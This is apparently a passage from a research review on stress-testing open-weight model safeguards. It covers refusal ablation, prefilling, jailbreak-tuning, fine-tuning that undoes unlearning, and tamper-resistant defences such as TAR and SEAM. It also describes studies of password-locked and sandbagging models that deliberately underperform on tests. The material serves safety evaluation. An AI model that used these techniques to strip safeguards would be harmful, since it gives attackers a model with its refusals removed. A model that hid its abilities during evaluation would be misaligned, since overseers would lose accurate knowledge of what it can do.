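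The experiment shows that someone can restore much of a base model's behaviour, but not how close the result is to OpenAI's base model. The difference may not matter much to an attacker. Someone who only wants gpt-oss to stop refusing doesn't need a base model, and ablation or fine-tuning on a few harmful examples would probably cost less than Morris's method.

### Whether to release the base

The best argument for releasing the base model is that it lets researchers find out what later training changed. *Tracing mechanisms of sycophantic agreement in language models* (2026) studies why models agree with a user's wrong opinion. In Llama 3.1 8B, the base model already had the mechanism, but some of the components involved had more than twice the effect after instruction tuning. Researchers with only the instruction-tuned model might have concluded that the later training had created the problem.

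Developers also rarely publish their safety training data, so *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) focuses on base models, where researchers can control the training themselves. Base models are also useful to companies, which can train them for specialised jobs without first undoing another developer's refusal training.

Outsiders can also use a base model to study what was in the pretraining data, for example by testing which texts it has memorised. This doesn't always require the original base, since Morris's version reproduced passages from three of the six books he tried. Such research is much easier with OLMo and Apertus, whose developers disclose their training data.

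Recent base models are less useful than older ones for showing what a model is like before any safety training. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) notes that developers may have trained recent base models on other models' outputs, and treats davinci-002, an older OpenAI model, as a relatively clean example. Comparing a recent base model with its instruction-tuned version still shows what the later training did, but the base model may already have some chatbot habits.

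Some developers may withhold the base checkpoint because releasing it gives attackers a capable model without refusal training, and having both checkpoints lets them isolate what safety training changed. But withholding it currently adds little protection, because attackers can already remove the refusals from an instruction-tuned model for a few dollars. Publishing only the instruction-tuned version is therefore not an adequate safeguard if a developer thinks the model would be too dangerous without refusals. Releasing the base as well usually adds little risk for a developer who already accepts that danger.

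Withholding the base model would matter much more if developers found a way to make refusals very hard to remove, because attackers could easily avoid that safeguard by using a published base. Filtering pretraining data doesn't have this weakness, because the base lacks the filtered knowledge too.

### What to test when both are public

A developer that plans to publish the base model should measure what the model can do after someone has trained it to answer questions. Testing the raw model isn't enough, because it may fail questions that it could answer correctly after this training. Suppose a tester gets the following results on 100 difficult questions in a dangerous field.

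| Version tested | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| Raw base | 5 |
| Base with examples in the prompt | 40 |
| Base fine-tuned to follow instructions, without refusals | 70 |
| Instruction-tuned version with refusals removed | 65 |

The release decision should rest on the higher result, 70, because an attacker can start from either checkpoint. In practice the instruction-tuned checkpoint may well score higher, especially on tasks that need long reasoning, so the tester has to try both. Casper and colleagues note that training on a few examples can raise a model's abilities well above what the developer advertised. A tester should therefore also train the base checkpoint on material from the dangerous field, as a serious attacker would.

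The tester also has to check whether the base model refuses, since a low score for a model like Qwen3.5-9B could reflect refusals instead of missing knowledge. Getting around those refusals with examples in the prompt may not bring out everything the model knows. In the discussion of *Base LLMs refuse too*, one commenter with experience of unpublished tests says that models often give weaker answers to extremely harmful requests when prompted with examples than after fine-tuning. The commenter gives no data, but a developer can check the claim by running the same questions with both methods.

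## Head-to-head comparisons of API-only and white-box attacks

Most of the experiments so far tested one kind of attack, so they don't show how much a tester without the weights would have missed. To find out, Che and colleagues ran 11 attacks on the same 65 models. On one model, the best attack through the prompt raised accuracy on questions about hazardous biology from 26% to 28%, while the best attack on the weights or activations raised it to 66%.

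### The models and the attacks

Che and colleagues used eight unlearning methods to train copies of Llama 3 8B Instruct to forget hazardous biology. They saved eight versions of the model during each training run and added one version that other researchers had published. They tested every version on the biology questions in WMDP, where guessing scores 25%.

A model can also reach 25% because the training has ruined it. The researchers therefore calculated an unlearning score that subtracts any loss of general ability:

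score = (fall in biology score − fall in general ability) / (original biology score − 0.25)

A method called representation rerouting lowered the biology score from 0.70 to 0.26 and a weighted average of three general tests by about 0.01. Its unlearning score is (0.44 − 0.01) / 0.45 = 0.96, where 1 is perfect.

Five of the attacks changed only the prompt. GCG and the older AutoPrompt used gradients to search for text, another search used token probabilities, a language model wrote and revised prompts, and the researchers wrote one prompt by hand. The six tampering attacks changed the model. Two added small changes to its activations, one deleted the least important weights (pruning), and three fine-tuned it on either harmless encyclopedia text or biology papers. Every attack had to use the same change for all questions, so it couldn't succeed by forcing the correct multiple-choice answer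 to just one.

The table shows the version with the highest unlearning score for each method.

| Unlearning method | What the training does | WMDP biology score | After best prompt attack | After best tampering attack | Unlearning score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (original model) | – | 70% | 75% | 71% | 0.00 |
| Gradient difference | Makes the model worse at predicting hazardous text but not other text | 25% | 27% | 67% | 0.17 |
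| RMU | Scrambles activations on hazardous text | 26% | 34% | 57% | 0.84 |
| RMU with adversarial training | Does the same while an attack disturbs the activations | 32% | 39% | 64% | 0.73 |
| Representation noising | Pushes activations on hazardous text towards random noise | 29% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 |
| ELM | Teaches the model to write as if it didn't know the subject | 24% | 38% | 71% | 0.95 |
| Representation rerouting | Sends activations on the subject in unrelated directions | 26% | 28% | 66% | 0.96 |
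| TAR | Trains the model against simulated fine-tuning attacks | 28% | 29% | 36% | 0.09 |
| PB&J | Removes directions in the activations that the subject depends on | 31% | 32% | 64% | 0.85 |

Gradient difference and TAR left the models barely able to write fluently, so their results mean little. For the other six methods, the best prompt attack raised the biology score by 1 to 14 points, and the best tampering attack raised it by 31 to 47.

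These figures may understate the gap between API-only and white-box testing, because a tester with only an API can't directly run GCG or AutoPrompt, which were the most effective prompt attacks. On the other hand, Che and colleagues didn't try the strongest methods that work through an API, such as a large group of human attackers or an attacking model trained by reinforcement learning.

### How many different attacks a tester needs

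Each model has 11 results, one for each attack, but these could reflect only a few underlying weaknesses. If every model that gained 10 points under one attack gained 20 under another, a single number would describe both results. Che and colleagues used principal component analysis to look for patterns of this kind and found that three components explained 89% of the variation in attack success across the 65 models.

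Results from the prompt attacks were especially similar, with correlations between 0.78 and 0.97, so a tester who has run one learns fairly little from running another. Results from the tampering attacks varied more, and those from fine-tuning on biology papers differed most from the rest. A tester with limited time should therefore choose attacks from different families.

The 89% figure comes from versions of a single 8-billion-parameter model, most of them saved during the same eight training runs. Models from different developers might vary in more ways.

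### Predicting prompt attacks that nobody has tried

Che and colleagues also tested whether tampering could predict how well a model would resist new prompt attacks. None of the unlearning methods used the five prompt attacks in training, so those attacks could stand in for ones that don't exist yet. Models that lost more of their unlearning to pruning, small internal changes or fine-tuning on harmless text tended to do worse against the prompt attacks.

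Fine-tuning on biology papers gave a cautious estimate of the worst case. The better of LoRA and full fine-tuning did at least as well as the best prompt attack on 64 of the 65 models.

For a harder test, the researchers used a private prompt attack from the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), an attack known only to the AISI-affiliated authors. Fine-tuning did at least as well as this attack on 60 of the 65 models. Correlations with the attack's success were weaker than before, but pruning and fine-tuning on harmless text still tracked it.

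Adding tampering results to prompt results somewhat improved predictions of a model's worst case. With four attacks as predictors, the correlation between predicted and actual results rose from 0.77 to 0.83. Tampering results did not consistently help predict the average prompt attack, which other prompt attacks already predicted well. They also only weakly predicted how the models would do on AISI's own biology test, so a tester can't assume that they carry over to other tasks.

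Che and colleagues repeated the comparison on nine existing versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct, eight trained to refuse harmful requests and one trained to comply. Fine-tuning beat the best of the five prompt attacks on all eight models trained to refuse. With only nine models, however, the researchers found no clear correlation between how well the two kinds of attack worked.

The comparison also included Cascade, a private multi-turn attack from the company Haize Labs. Tampering results correlated with Cascade's success but generally did not exceed it. Fine-tuning therefore doesn't always give a cautious estimate of how well other attacks will work, especially multi-turn ones.

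### From a fine-tuning result to an unseen prompt

If a small change to the weights brings knowledge back, the unlearning probably blocked the knowledge without erasing it, and an untried prompt might get past the same block. Che and colleagues therefore recommend tampering tests even for models whose weights will stay private.

A simple inequality shows how far this reasoning goes. Let s(w, x) be the score of a model with weights w on prompt x, and let d be a change to the weights:

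max over x of s(w, x) ≤ max over x and d of s(w + d, x)

The right side can't be smaller than the left, because it includes the case where the weights are unchanged (d = 0). A perfect search over both prompts and weight changes would therefore give an upper bound on what any prompt could do. In practice, testers try a few weight changes with a fixed prompt, and the result can fall below what the best prompt would achieve. This is why the private AISI attack beat fine-tuning on five models.

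The estimate can also be much too high. After representation rerouting, fine-tuning raised the biology score to 66%, but the best prompt found raised it only to 28%. An undiscovered prompt might get close to 66%, or no such prompt might exist, since changing the weights can do things that no input can. This uncertainty matters a great deal for an API product but hardly matters for an open-weight release, because an attacker can fine-tune the model instead.

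### Whether fine-tuning reveals knowledge or teaches it

A sceptic could argue that the fine-tuned models relearned the biology from the papers in the training data. If so, the result would show that the model learns quickly, but not that the knowledge survived unlearning.

Two of Che and colleagues' results suggest that the attacks added little new knowledge. Their shortest attack changed the weights once, using 64 harmless biology texts of at most 512 tokens each, or about 33,000 tokens in total, yet it raised the score by more than 25 points for six of the eight methods. So little harmless text could hardly teach a model hazardous biology. The same set of attacks raised the original model's score by only one point, from 70% to 71%.

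The paper's main claim is that 16 training steps undo the best unlearning methods. Its settings also include runs of 25 and 50 steps, so the one-step result is the safer evidence.

Another check is to give the same training to a model that never had the knowledge. Suppose the unlearned model rises from 26% to 66%, and a similar model trained from the start without hazardous biology rises from 26% to 31%. Teaching would then explain about 5 of the 40 points. Whether the training taught the knowledge or recovered it has limited importance for a decision to publish weights, because the model is dangerous either way if an attacker can cheaply teach it the missing knowledge with public data.

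### Tests on deliberately hidden abilities

Researchers can avoid the problem by hiding an ability themselves, so that they know it is there. In *Stress-Testing Capability Elicitation With Password-Locked Models*, Greenblatt, Roger and colleagues (2024) trained models to perform well only when the prompt contained a password and to imitate a much weaker model otherwise. They then tried to recover the ability without the password.

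On tasks with long answers, such as programming, fine-tuning on a single good example often recovered most of the hidden ability. Multiple-choice questions required a few hundred examples, probably because the model learns less from a single letter than from a full answer. Fine-tuning on one group of problems also restored the model's ability to solve others, including some locked with different passwords.

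The method was less reliable with poor examples. When a weaker model supplied the answers, performance stayed below the hidden level no matter how many examples the researchers used. Reinforcement learning could often close most of this gap if the researchers could recognise good answers. When a model is more capable than the available experts, a tester may have neither good examples nor a way to score answers.

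*The Elicitation Game* (Hofstätter, van der Weij and colleagues, 2025) compares prompting, activation steering and fine-tuning on such models. In that comparison, according to *Reference-Grafting Matches Fine-Tuning at Eliciting Sandbagged Capabilities* (Le, Tan and Williams-King, 2026), prompting and fine-tuning could recover hidden abilities on multiple-choice questions but steering could not, and only fine-tuning worked for writing code. Hofstätter and colleagues recommend fine-tuning wherever possible.

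Le and colleagues challenge the result on steering. Ordinary steering adds a fixed amount along a direction r, while their method sets the activation's position along r to the value t that it has when the model performs honestly:

x' = x − r(r·x) + t·r

With t = 0, this is the same as ablation. In one small Qwen model, the position was −28 when the model was locked and 68 when it was unlocked, and the ability returned only above about 31. Ablation moves the position only to 0, which is too low, but setting it to 68 restores the ability.

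Across 11 locked models with 1.5 billion to 32 billion parameters, this edit recovered 94% to 101% of the lost performance, about the same as fine-tuning. It recovered 94% and 99% on two of the locked models released with *The Elicitation Game*, but only 44% on a third. An edit using a direction computed from school science questions also unlocked hazardous biology. That edit contains no biology, so it can't have taught the model any.

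The method's weakness is that the tester needs examples of the model performing honestly, which Le and colleagues usually got with the password. Without the password, they recovered only about 28%. *Activation Flow* (2026) reduces this problem by estimating the honest activations from 40 correct answers. It raised average accuracy on six locked models from 5% to 85%, compared with 88% for fine-tuning.

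In *Eliciting sandbagged LLM capability via structural interventions on attention-head functional networks*, Niyigaba, Prasad and colleagues (2026) studied four models, including gpt-oss-20b, that were prompted to answer wrongly. They recovered some of the models' ability by switching off a small share of the attention heads, which move information between tokens.

None of these methods is certain to work. Hofstätter and colleagues also made a harder version of their models with circuit breaking (also called representation rerouting). When Le and colleagues rebuilt it, neither their own method nor fine-tuning recovered more than 19% of the lost performance, although the password still restored nearly all of it. A tester who relied on those attacks would have wrongly concluded that the model lacked the ability.

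The scoring method can also make an attack look more effective than it is. Le and colleagues tested the edit on the circuit-broken model released by Hofstätter and colleagues. When they compared only the probabilities of the answer letters, the edit appeared to recover 89% of the performance. When the model wrote freely, much of its text was incoherent, and the figure fell to 35%.

### A blind test with different levels of access

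Testers in these experiments knew that the models were hiding something. In *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (Taylor, Black and colleagues, 2025), testers did not know which models were sandbagging, or deliberately performing below their ability on a test. One team at AISI and partner organisations made five versions of Llama 3.3 70B, some with locked abilities and some harmless, and another team had to tell them apart.

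The testing team first spent up to 160 hours reading the models' answers, trying prompts and examining activations, but wasn't allowed to train the models. It classified only one of the five models correctly. With up to 80 more hours and permission to fine-tune, it got two right. Prompting and reading answers failed largely because the locked models imitated a real, weaker model. The activation tests did better but gave false alarms, some of them caused by harmless habits the other team had added, such as overusing double negatives.

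Fine-tuning was much better at recovering abilities than at identifying which models had hidden them. A single correct demonstration of the test task restored full performance in every locked model, but it sometimes improved the harmless models too. Recovering the ability matters more for a release decision, because the developer mainly needs to know what the model can do after training.

Training on demonstrations from tasks that a model already performed honestly did not unlock the other tasks, whereas Greenblatt and colleagues had found that unlocking spread widely. The difference may be that their training examples came from locked tasks. Training a model on something it already does well does not push it to change its behavior elsewhere. A tester should therefore train on examples from each dangerous field that the release decision depends on.

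### The case for white-box audits and the objections

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* argues that outside auditors should have white-box access even to models that the public will use only through an API. Casper, Ezell and colleagues point out that many black-box attacks are only indirect versions of white-box ones, because they estimate gradients or transfer attacks from open models.

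They also argue that queries can reveal a fault but can't show that a fault is absent. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a model flatters users by adapting to their politics. An auditor with only API access can only try examples, while one with access to activations can test whether the model represents the user's politics at all. If it doesn't, it is much less likely to adapt to them. The blind test above suggests some caution, since activation tests can be hard to interpret.

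Casper, Ezell and colleagues concede that some black-box methods, including attacks by people, compete well with white-box methods against language models. Their case for white-box access doesn't depend on white-box attacks doing better in every comparison, because the two approaches tend to find different failures.

Developers object to white-box access mainly because it risks leaks. Casper, Ezell and colleagues propose giving auditors de facto white-box access through an interface, or having them work at the developer's offices, as the International Atomic Energy Agency's inspectors do at nuclear sites. Contracts and conflict-of-interest rules, like those for financial auditors, could add protection. Casper, Ezell and colleagues also suggest that employees may be a greater risk than auditors, because competitors regularly recruit employees. But nobody has yet built an interface that allows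 every white-box test and also prevents users from reconstructing the weights.

Cost is a weaker objection to the attacks themselves. Che and colleagues' GCG attacks needed between 5,120 and 25,600 passes through the model, and their fine-tuning runs took at most 50 training steps. Hosting auditors on site and running much larger training projects would cost more.

The shortage of skill is harder to solve. Casper, Ezell and colleagues note that finding good settings for fine-tuning can take weeks or months, and that auditors could save much of this time by using the developer's code and documentation. Even then, access doesn't guarantee a correct answer, as the specialists in the blind test found. A poorly run white-box test could be worse than no test if it gives people false confidence in a model.

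### What testing through an API still adds

When a company hosts a model, open-weight or not, testers can't tell from the weights alone whether the company's filters work, so they have to send requests to the complete system. Separate access to the model also helps, because from outside it can be hard to tell whether the filter or the model blocked a request.

Testers who have a model's weights still need to test it in long conversations, which they can do with a private copy. Che and colleagues' tampering attacks used single questions, and Cascade did about as well as those attacks or better by building up its requests over several turns.

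Ordinary use can also reveal problems that an attacker would never look for. Finding GPT-4o's excessive flattery, for example, did not require gradients or fine-tuning. A model that testers have trained to comply with harmful requests may behave quite differently from the one most people will use, so developers also need to study the unaltered model in everyday conversations.

Casper, O'Brien and colleagues recommend research on releasing models in stages, with limited access before the weights become public. A developer could first offer a model through an API, watch for unexpected uses, and still change the model or cancel the release of its weights.

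## Stress tests of safeguards built to survive tampering

A few dollars' worth of fine-tuning or ablation removes ordinary refusal training from an open-weight model. Unlearning resisted attacks little better when Che and colleagues tested it. Some researchers have therefore tried to build safeguards that still work after an attacker changes the weights. A developer could rely on such a safeguard in a release decision only if it also withstands tests by people who didn't design it.

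### How the safeguards work

To make a model unlearn something, the developer trains it to do badly on hazardous text while changing its behavior on ordinary text as little as possible. Representation noising (RepNoise), which Che and colleagues tested, is one such method. This kind of training usually does not account for how the model will change if someone trains it further.

Tamirisa, Bharathi and colleagues (2024) tried to solve this problem in *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*. Their method, TAR, starts with a model that already has a safeguard, such as unlearning. In each round of training, the software simulates an attacker by fine-tuning the model on harmful data for several steps, and measures how harmful the result is. It then goes back to the weights from before the attack and adjusts them so that the same attack would do less damage. If a(w) stands for the weights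 w after attack a, and H measures harm, TAR tries to minimise

loss(w) = average over simulated attacks of H(a(w))

along with a second term that preserves the model's behaviour on harmless text. Suppose one version of a model answers 1% of harmful requests before an attack and 90% afterwards, while another answers 3% before and 40% afterwards. Ordinary safety training would favour the version that starts at 1%, and TAR would favour the one that ends at 40%.

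Another approach lets the attacker retrain the model but makes the retraining ruin it. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* describes one such safeguard, SEAM, which trains the model to push the gradient of the loss on harmful answers and the gradient of the loss on harmless answers in opposite directions. Suppose a model has only two weights, and the gradients are (1, 2) for harmful answers and (−1, −2) for harmless ones. To improve the harmful answers, an attacker moves the weights against the first gradient, by (−0.1, −0.2). This lowers the harmful loss by about 0.1 × 1 + 0.2 × 2 = 0.5, but it raises the harmless loss by the same amount, so the model gets worse at harmless answers.

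All of these methods start from a model that has already learned the dangerous material. Developers can instead filter the pretraining data so that the model never sees most of that material. They have to do this before the most expensive stage of training, and if they later find that the filter was too weak, they may have to start again.

### Claims that failed when others ran the tests

Tamirisa and colleagues, who designed TAR, tested it against 28 attacks, mostly variations of fine-tuning and some as long as 5,000 steps. They called it the first method to withstand such rigorous testing. The RepNoise paper reported that a protected model still refused over 90% of harmful questions after training on up to 10,000 harmful examples.

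Qi, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, retested the protected models that both teams had released, mostly using the kinds of attack that each team claimed its model could resist. The original RepNoise test had presented the training examples in the same order every time. Qi and colleagues first made only small changes, shuffling the examples and running each attack five times. With two of the three training settings they tried, the worst of the five runs left the protected model about as harmful as an ordinary Llama 2 7B Chat after the same attack.

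TAR had the same problem. The protected version of Llama 3 8B scored about 25% on the WMDP biology questions, no better than guessing. Tamirisa and colleagues had reported that two of three attacks did not raise this score and that the third raised it to about 45%. When Qi and colleagues ran each attack five times, the best run of each scored above 60%, close to the original model's score.

The published figures fell within the range of the new runs, so the first tests weren't wrong, but they were too few. An attacker can keep trying and needs to succeed only once. If an attack works in one run out of five, the chance that at least one of ten runs works is 1 − 0.8¹⁰, or about 89%.

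Qi and colleagues then replaced the custom training software with a widely used standard version, and the attacks became more reliable. In the attacks that failed against TAR, the gradients in the first few steps were enormous, and the resulting changes to the weights probably broke the model before it could learn anything. When the researchers made the earliest changes smaller, the attack recovered most of the model's biology score every time, so TAR's protection apparently depended on attackers not making this adjustment.

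The original TAR paper already showed that fine-tuning with LoRA largely broke the safeguard, but only two of its 28 attacks used LoRA, and the main results gave the average over all 28. Suppose 26 attacks leave a model at 25% and two raise it to 65%. The average is about 28%, which looks safe, but an attacker would choose one of the two that worked. Twenty of the 28 attacks also used the same kind of fine-tuning on the same data with different settings, so the number of attacks made the test look broader than it was.

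The scoring method also affected the results. Evaluators usually score WMDP by comparing the probabilities the model gives to the letters A, B, C and D. On an early version of TAR, Qi and colleagues instead put each question in the model's normal chat format and had GPT-4o or a person find the answer in the full reply. Accuracy rose from about 25% to over 45% without any change to the weights. A later version of TAR fixed this weakness but became too cautious about harmless biology questions.

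RepNoise and TAR are both supposed to remove information from a model, but training on harmless data brought it back, as in Che and colleagues' tests. RepNoise largely failed after fine-tuning on 100 harmless examples, and the TAR model recovered much of its hazardous biology score after training on the text it was supposed to remember. Any developer who claims that a model has unlearned something can easily run this check, because it requires no hazardous data.

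Qi and colleagues compare a good claim about a safeguard to the rating on a safe. A TL-15 rating means a safe can withstand an expert with a limited set of common tools for 15 minutes, not that nobody can open it. A developer could similarly claim that a safeguard withstands a certain amount of fine-tuning. But testers would have to look hard for the best attack within that limit, repeat it with different random seeds, and report the worst result instead of the average. Qi and colleagues add that a safeguard that survives only harmless fine-tuning is still useful, as long as the developer describes it that way.

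### TamperBench and the value of tuning each attack

Papers on tamper resistance use different attacks, data and scores, so their results are hard to compare. The results also tend to be optimistic. According to *TamperBench*, designers often report that their safeguards withstand thousands or tens of thousands of fine-tuning steps, while tests by others have found that the best withstand several hundred.

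Five of the 21 models in *TamperBench* are versions of Llama 3 8B Instruct with published defences. For each model and each of nine attacks, the software tried 40 combinations of training settings. It kept the combination that produced the most harmful answers without lowering the score on MMLU-Pro, a test of general ability, by more than a tenth. This limit prevents the search from choosing a badly damaged model that complies with every request. Without it, the most harmful version of Qwen3-8B after full fine-tuning scored 18% on MMLU-Pro, down from 59%.

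The harmfulness scores run from 0 to 1 and depend on whether each reply complies and how specific and convincing it is. The table gives the average over the 21 models for the six attacks that train on harmful data.

| Attack | Average harmfulness |
|---|---|
| Jailbreak-tuning with competing objectives | 0.84 |
| Full fine-tuning | 0.82 |
| LoRA fine-tuning | 0.81 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with a backdoor | 0.79 |
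| Fine-tuning in several languages | 0.76 |
| Jailbreak-tuning with an unusual writing style | 0.76 |

Jailbreak-tuning fine-tunes a model to comply with requests that contain a jailbreak. The competing-objectives version, which sets the model's helpfulness against its safety training, was the most effective attack on 14 of the 21 models. A tester who ran only this attack would have missed the worst result on the other seven. An attack on the activations had a comparatively mild effect on models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. Fine-tuning on harmless data also raised harmfulness.

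Each of the five defended models scored above 0.74 under at least one attack. TAR did best, lowering the worst score by 0.12, but its MMLU-Pro score was only about 18% before any attack, compared with 45% for the undefended model. A developer would be unlikely to release a model with such a large loss in performance. Most of the loss came from wrong answers, though some came from not giving answers in the requested format.

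*TamperBench* also applied seven defences to three models, using the settings recommended in the defences' original papers. Four barely changed the average harmfulness after malicious attacks on Llama 3 8B Instruct and Qwen3-8B. TAR reduced it from 0.85 to 0.79 on Llama 3 8B Instruct and had no effect on the other two models.

*TamperBench* includes a test with a weaker attacker, which the designers of these defences might say they had in mind. The attack uses at most 64 training steps and only 2% harmful data. *TamperBench* also tunes the settings of two defences, and a tuned version of one, Booster, cut the harmfulness of Qwen3-8B after this attack from 0.56 to 0.07. The improvement on Llama 3 8B was much smaller, from 0.56 to 0.41. Against a full-strength LoRA attack, every version of both defences left harmfulness at 0.82 or higher.

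The same defence can therefore look excellent or useless depending on how hard the attacker tries. Booster might protect someone whose training data accidentally contains a few harmful examples. It wouldn't stop someone who wants a harmful model, because they can use as much harmful data as they like and search for settings that work, as the testers did.

Most of these models are small, but preliminary tests on two larger ones give no sign that size helps a model resist tampering. After LoRA fine-tuning on only 64 harmful examples, Llama 3 70B Instruct reached 0.93, versus 0.83 for the 8-billion-parameter version, and Qwen3-32B reached 0.86, versus 0.81 for Qwen3-8B.

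### Attacks that need no training

TAR and SEAM were designed to stop fine-tuning, but someone who wants harmful answers may not need to train the model. *Open-Weight LLM Fine-Tuning Defenses are Susceptible to Simple Attacks* tests both safeguards with prefilling and refusal-direction ablation. The researchers tried 96 versions of ablation on Llama 3.1 8B and counted an attack as successful if any version got a harmful answer. For the two safeguarded models, they also measured how well a single version worked when chosen in advance using other requests.

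| Llama 3.1 8B | No attack | Prefilling | Best of 96 ablations | One ablation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary refusal training | 13% | 20% | 85% | – |
| With SEAM | 2% | 6% | 73% | 58% |
| With TAR | 5% | 9% | 26% | 6% |

SEAM failed because its protection takes effect only during gradient-based training. Ablation subtracts a direction from the weights in one calculation, so it avoids the training steps that would ruin the model. After a single ablation, the SEAM model's MMLU score fell only from 63.0% to 61.5%.

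TAR's results are harder to interpret. It resisted ablation much better than SEAM did, but the model had again lost a lot of general ability, scoring 47.4% on MMLU compared with 68.0% for the ordinary version. The figures also vary within the paper. On another set of harmful requests, one table gives a success rate of 33% for the full ablation search and another gives 77%. In a later experiment, on the same kind of requests as in the table above, the rate was 83% instead of 26%. TAR's resistance to ablation may depend heavily on how the developer trains the model, so it would need to be tested again on every model.

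The researchers then tried to defend against ablation. Their method, abliteration-resistant tuning (ART), works much like TAR but simulates an ablation in each round instead of a fine-tuning attack. On Llama 3.1 8B, ART reduced the success rate of ablation from 99% to 65%, but fine-tuning still succeeded about 77% of the time. TAR alone reduced the success rate of fine-tuning to 50%. With both defences together, fine-tuning succeeded 43% of the time and ablation 67%. Each defence mainly helped against the attack it had simulated, and even the combination left the model easy to misuse.

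*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* (2026), an ICML workshop paper, reports a similar weakness in three models with different kinds of protection. They were Qwen3.5-9B, a recent general-purpose model; SafeLM-1.7B, a small model with safety measures in its pretraining; and Llama 3.2 1B with a self-destructing safeguard. One attack combined a malicious system prompt with prefilling, and the other ablated refusal. Harmful answers increased substantially, although neither attack involved training.

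The SafeLM result shows that adding a safeguard during pretraining doesn't necessarily make it durable. SafeLM's safety measures targeted the model's behaviour, which is easier to restore than missing knowledge.

### Leaving the knowledge out

In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025) tested filtering by training several models from scratch, each with 6.9 billion parameters. The models had the same design and were each trained on 550 billion tokens of text, but for some of them the researchers filtered out documents related to biological threats. This let them compare each filtered model with one trained on unfiltered text.

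The filter first searched every document for terms from a list. More than 90% of documents contained fewer than two of these terms and were kept without further review. A small language model trained to recognise hazardous biology could then review the rest and keep harmless documents that used the same terms. Filtering took less than 1% of the computing power used for training. In the strictest version, the researchers skipped the review and removed every document with two or more of the terms, which was about 8% of the main pretraining documents and 9% of those in a shorter final stage.

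O'Brien and colleagues measured the models' knowledge with WMDP's biology questions. They found that always choosing the longest answer scored 46%, so they left out questions that other models could answer from the choices alone. In a second test, they never showed the model the choices together, and checked which answer it assigned the highest probability. The filtered models did no better than chance on this test. The researchers observed no loss from filtering on tests of general knowledge, common sense and reading.

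The researchers then attacked the models by training them on hazardous biology papers for up to 10,000 steps and about 300 million tokens, using both LoRA and full fine-tuning. The filtered models withstood more than ten times as much of this training as models protected by the best methods applied after pretraining. Fine-tuning on ordinary encyclopedia text, the check that RepNoise and TAR had failed, quickly undid circuit breaking (representation rerouting). It didn't raise the filtered models' biology scores, which indicates that the hazardous knowledge was missing.

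O'Brien and colleagues point out that 10,000 steps is still not much training. The attack took about 17 hours on two GPUs, and the same attacker could run it for a week. The researchers think a lack of good data is more likely than a lack of compute to hold an attacker back. Creating the WMDP questions and the accompanying collection of papers cost over $200,000, even though both contain fairly harmless material chosen as a stand-in for dangerous material. Truly dangerous data may be much harder to collect, but nobody knows how much of it an attacker would need.

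Filtering has a more basic weakness, because a model can use information it never learned if someone puts it in the prompt. O'Brien and colleagues wrote 1,000 questions based on summaries of biology papers and asked them with and without the summaries. With the summaries, the filtered models did about as well as the unfiltered one. Adding circuit breaking prevented this by making the models bad at using such text in the prompt. But none of the models resisted when they were both fine-tuned and given the summaries.

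How much this matters depends on what the attacker can find. If a web search turns up the missing information, the attacker could read it without the model, which limits what the model adds. But the model might still help them understand and combine difficult documents, which multiple-choice questions about a short summary don't measure.

O'Brien and colleagues also tried to make the filtered models harder to retrain by teaching them false biology. This sometimes raised the models' scores on the hazardous questions, perhaps because even wrong text about biology helped them guess.

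The experiment was also limited to small models that had no instruction tuning and answered only multiple-choice questions. The researchers stopped training the unfiltered model when it reached about 50% on the original WMDP biology test. A larger model might work out more of the missing knowledge from what remains in its data. The filters also removed many harmless documents, which could cause problems that standard tests don't detect.

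### The same test on a genome model

Some developers of biological AI models already rely on filtering. Evo 2 is an open-weight model trained on DNA sequences, and its developers left out the genomes of viruses that infect animals, plants and other organisms with complex cells. Black, Hanke and colleagues (2025) tested how much of the missing ability an attacker could restore in *Open-weight genome language model safeguards*. They fine-tuned one copy of the 7-billion-parameter version on 110 genomes of viruses that infect humans and, as a control, another on viruses that infect only bacteria.

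One test measured perplexity, which is roughly the number of equally likely options the model is choosing among at each step. DNA has four letters, so random guessing gives a perplexity of 4. On 12 human viruses that were not in the training data, median perplexity was 3.83 for the original model, 3.73 for the control and 3.55 for the model trained on human viruses. The difference between the last two was not statistically significant. The model trained on human viruses reached 2.16 on the genomes it had trained on, so much of what it learned did not carry over to other viruses.

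In the other test, the models had to identify mutations that help the virus that causes COVID-19 escape the immune system, although none had been trained on that virus. The score is the chance that a model ranks a randomly chosen escape mutation above a randomly chosen non-escape mutation, so guessing gives 0.5. The original model and the control did no better than guessing. The attacked model scored 0.59, and an existing specialised tool scored 0.8.

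Black and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can partly get around data exclusion. The results support this, but the recovery was small, and the specialised tool is much better at the one practical task they tested. They studied only prediction, not the design of new sequences. They also had to reduce the amount of DNA the model could read at once, which may have made it weaker than someone with more computing power could make it.

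The two studies differ most in how easily an attacker could get the excluded data. O'Brien and colleagues expect the difficulty of collecting good data to protect a filtered language model. Black and colleagues used virus genomes that were already public, so that difficulty hardly applied. A developer who relies on filtering therefore needs to assess how hard the excluded material is to find, and to run the fine-tuning test with the best version an attacker could realistically obtain.

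### Why the tests need several kinds of attack

A safeguard can resist one kind of attack and fail against another because each attack reaches the harmful behaviour by a different route. Fine-tuning changes the weights through many small steps, and a developer can train a model so that those steps fail. Ablation makes one large change, which that training may not have covered. Prefilling doesn't change the weights. Resistance to one of these attacks is therefore weak evidence of resistance to the others, unless the safeguard removed something that all three depend on, such as the knowledge itself.

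*Beyond Harmful Fine-Tuning* therefore recommends that developers test prompts, internal representations and weights before release. Prefilling and ablation are sensible places to start because they take little effort. If either gets the model to answer freely, the developer can use the remaining time to measure the model's knowledge. If both fail, testers still need to try fine-tuning with several kinds of data and settings, including LoRA and harmless text.

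Testers should also combine attacks, because a real attacker can. On Llama 3.2 3B protected by SEAM, prefilling succeeded 20% of the time, ablation 41%, and the two together 80%. For a model with filtered pretraining data, the most informative combination is to fine-tune the model and then put relevant documents in the prompt, since this defeated every defence in *Deep Ignorance*. Running the same test on an older open-weight model would show how much of the danger comes from the new model rather than the documents.

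## How attack results are scored and weighed against a release

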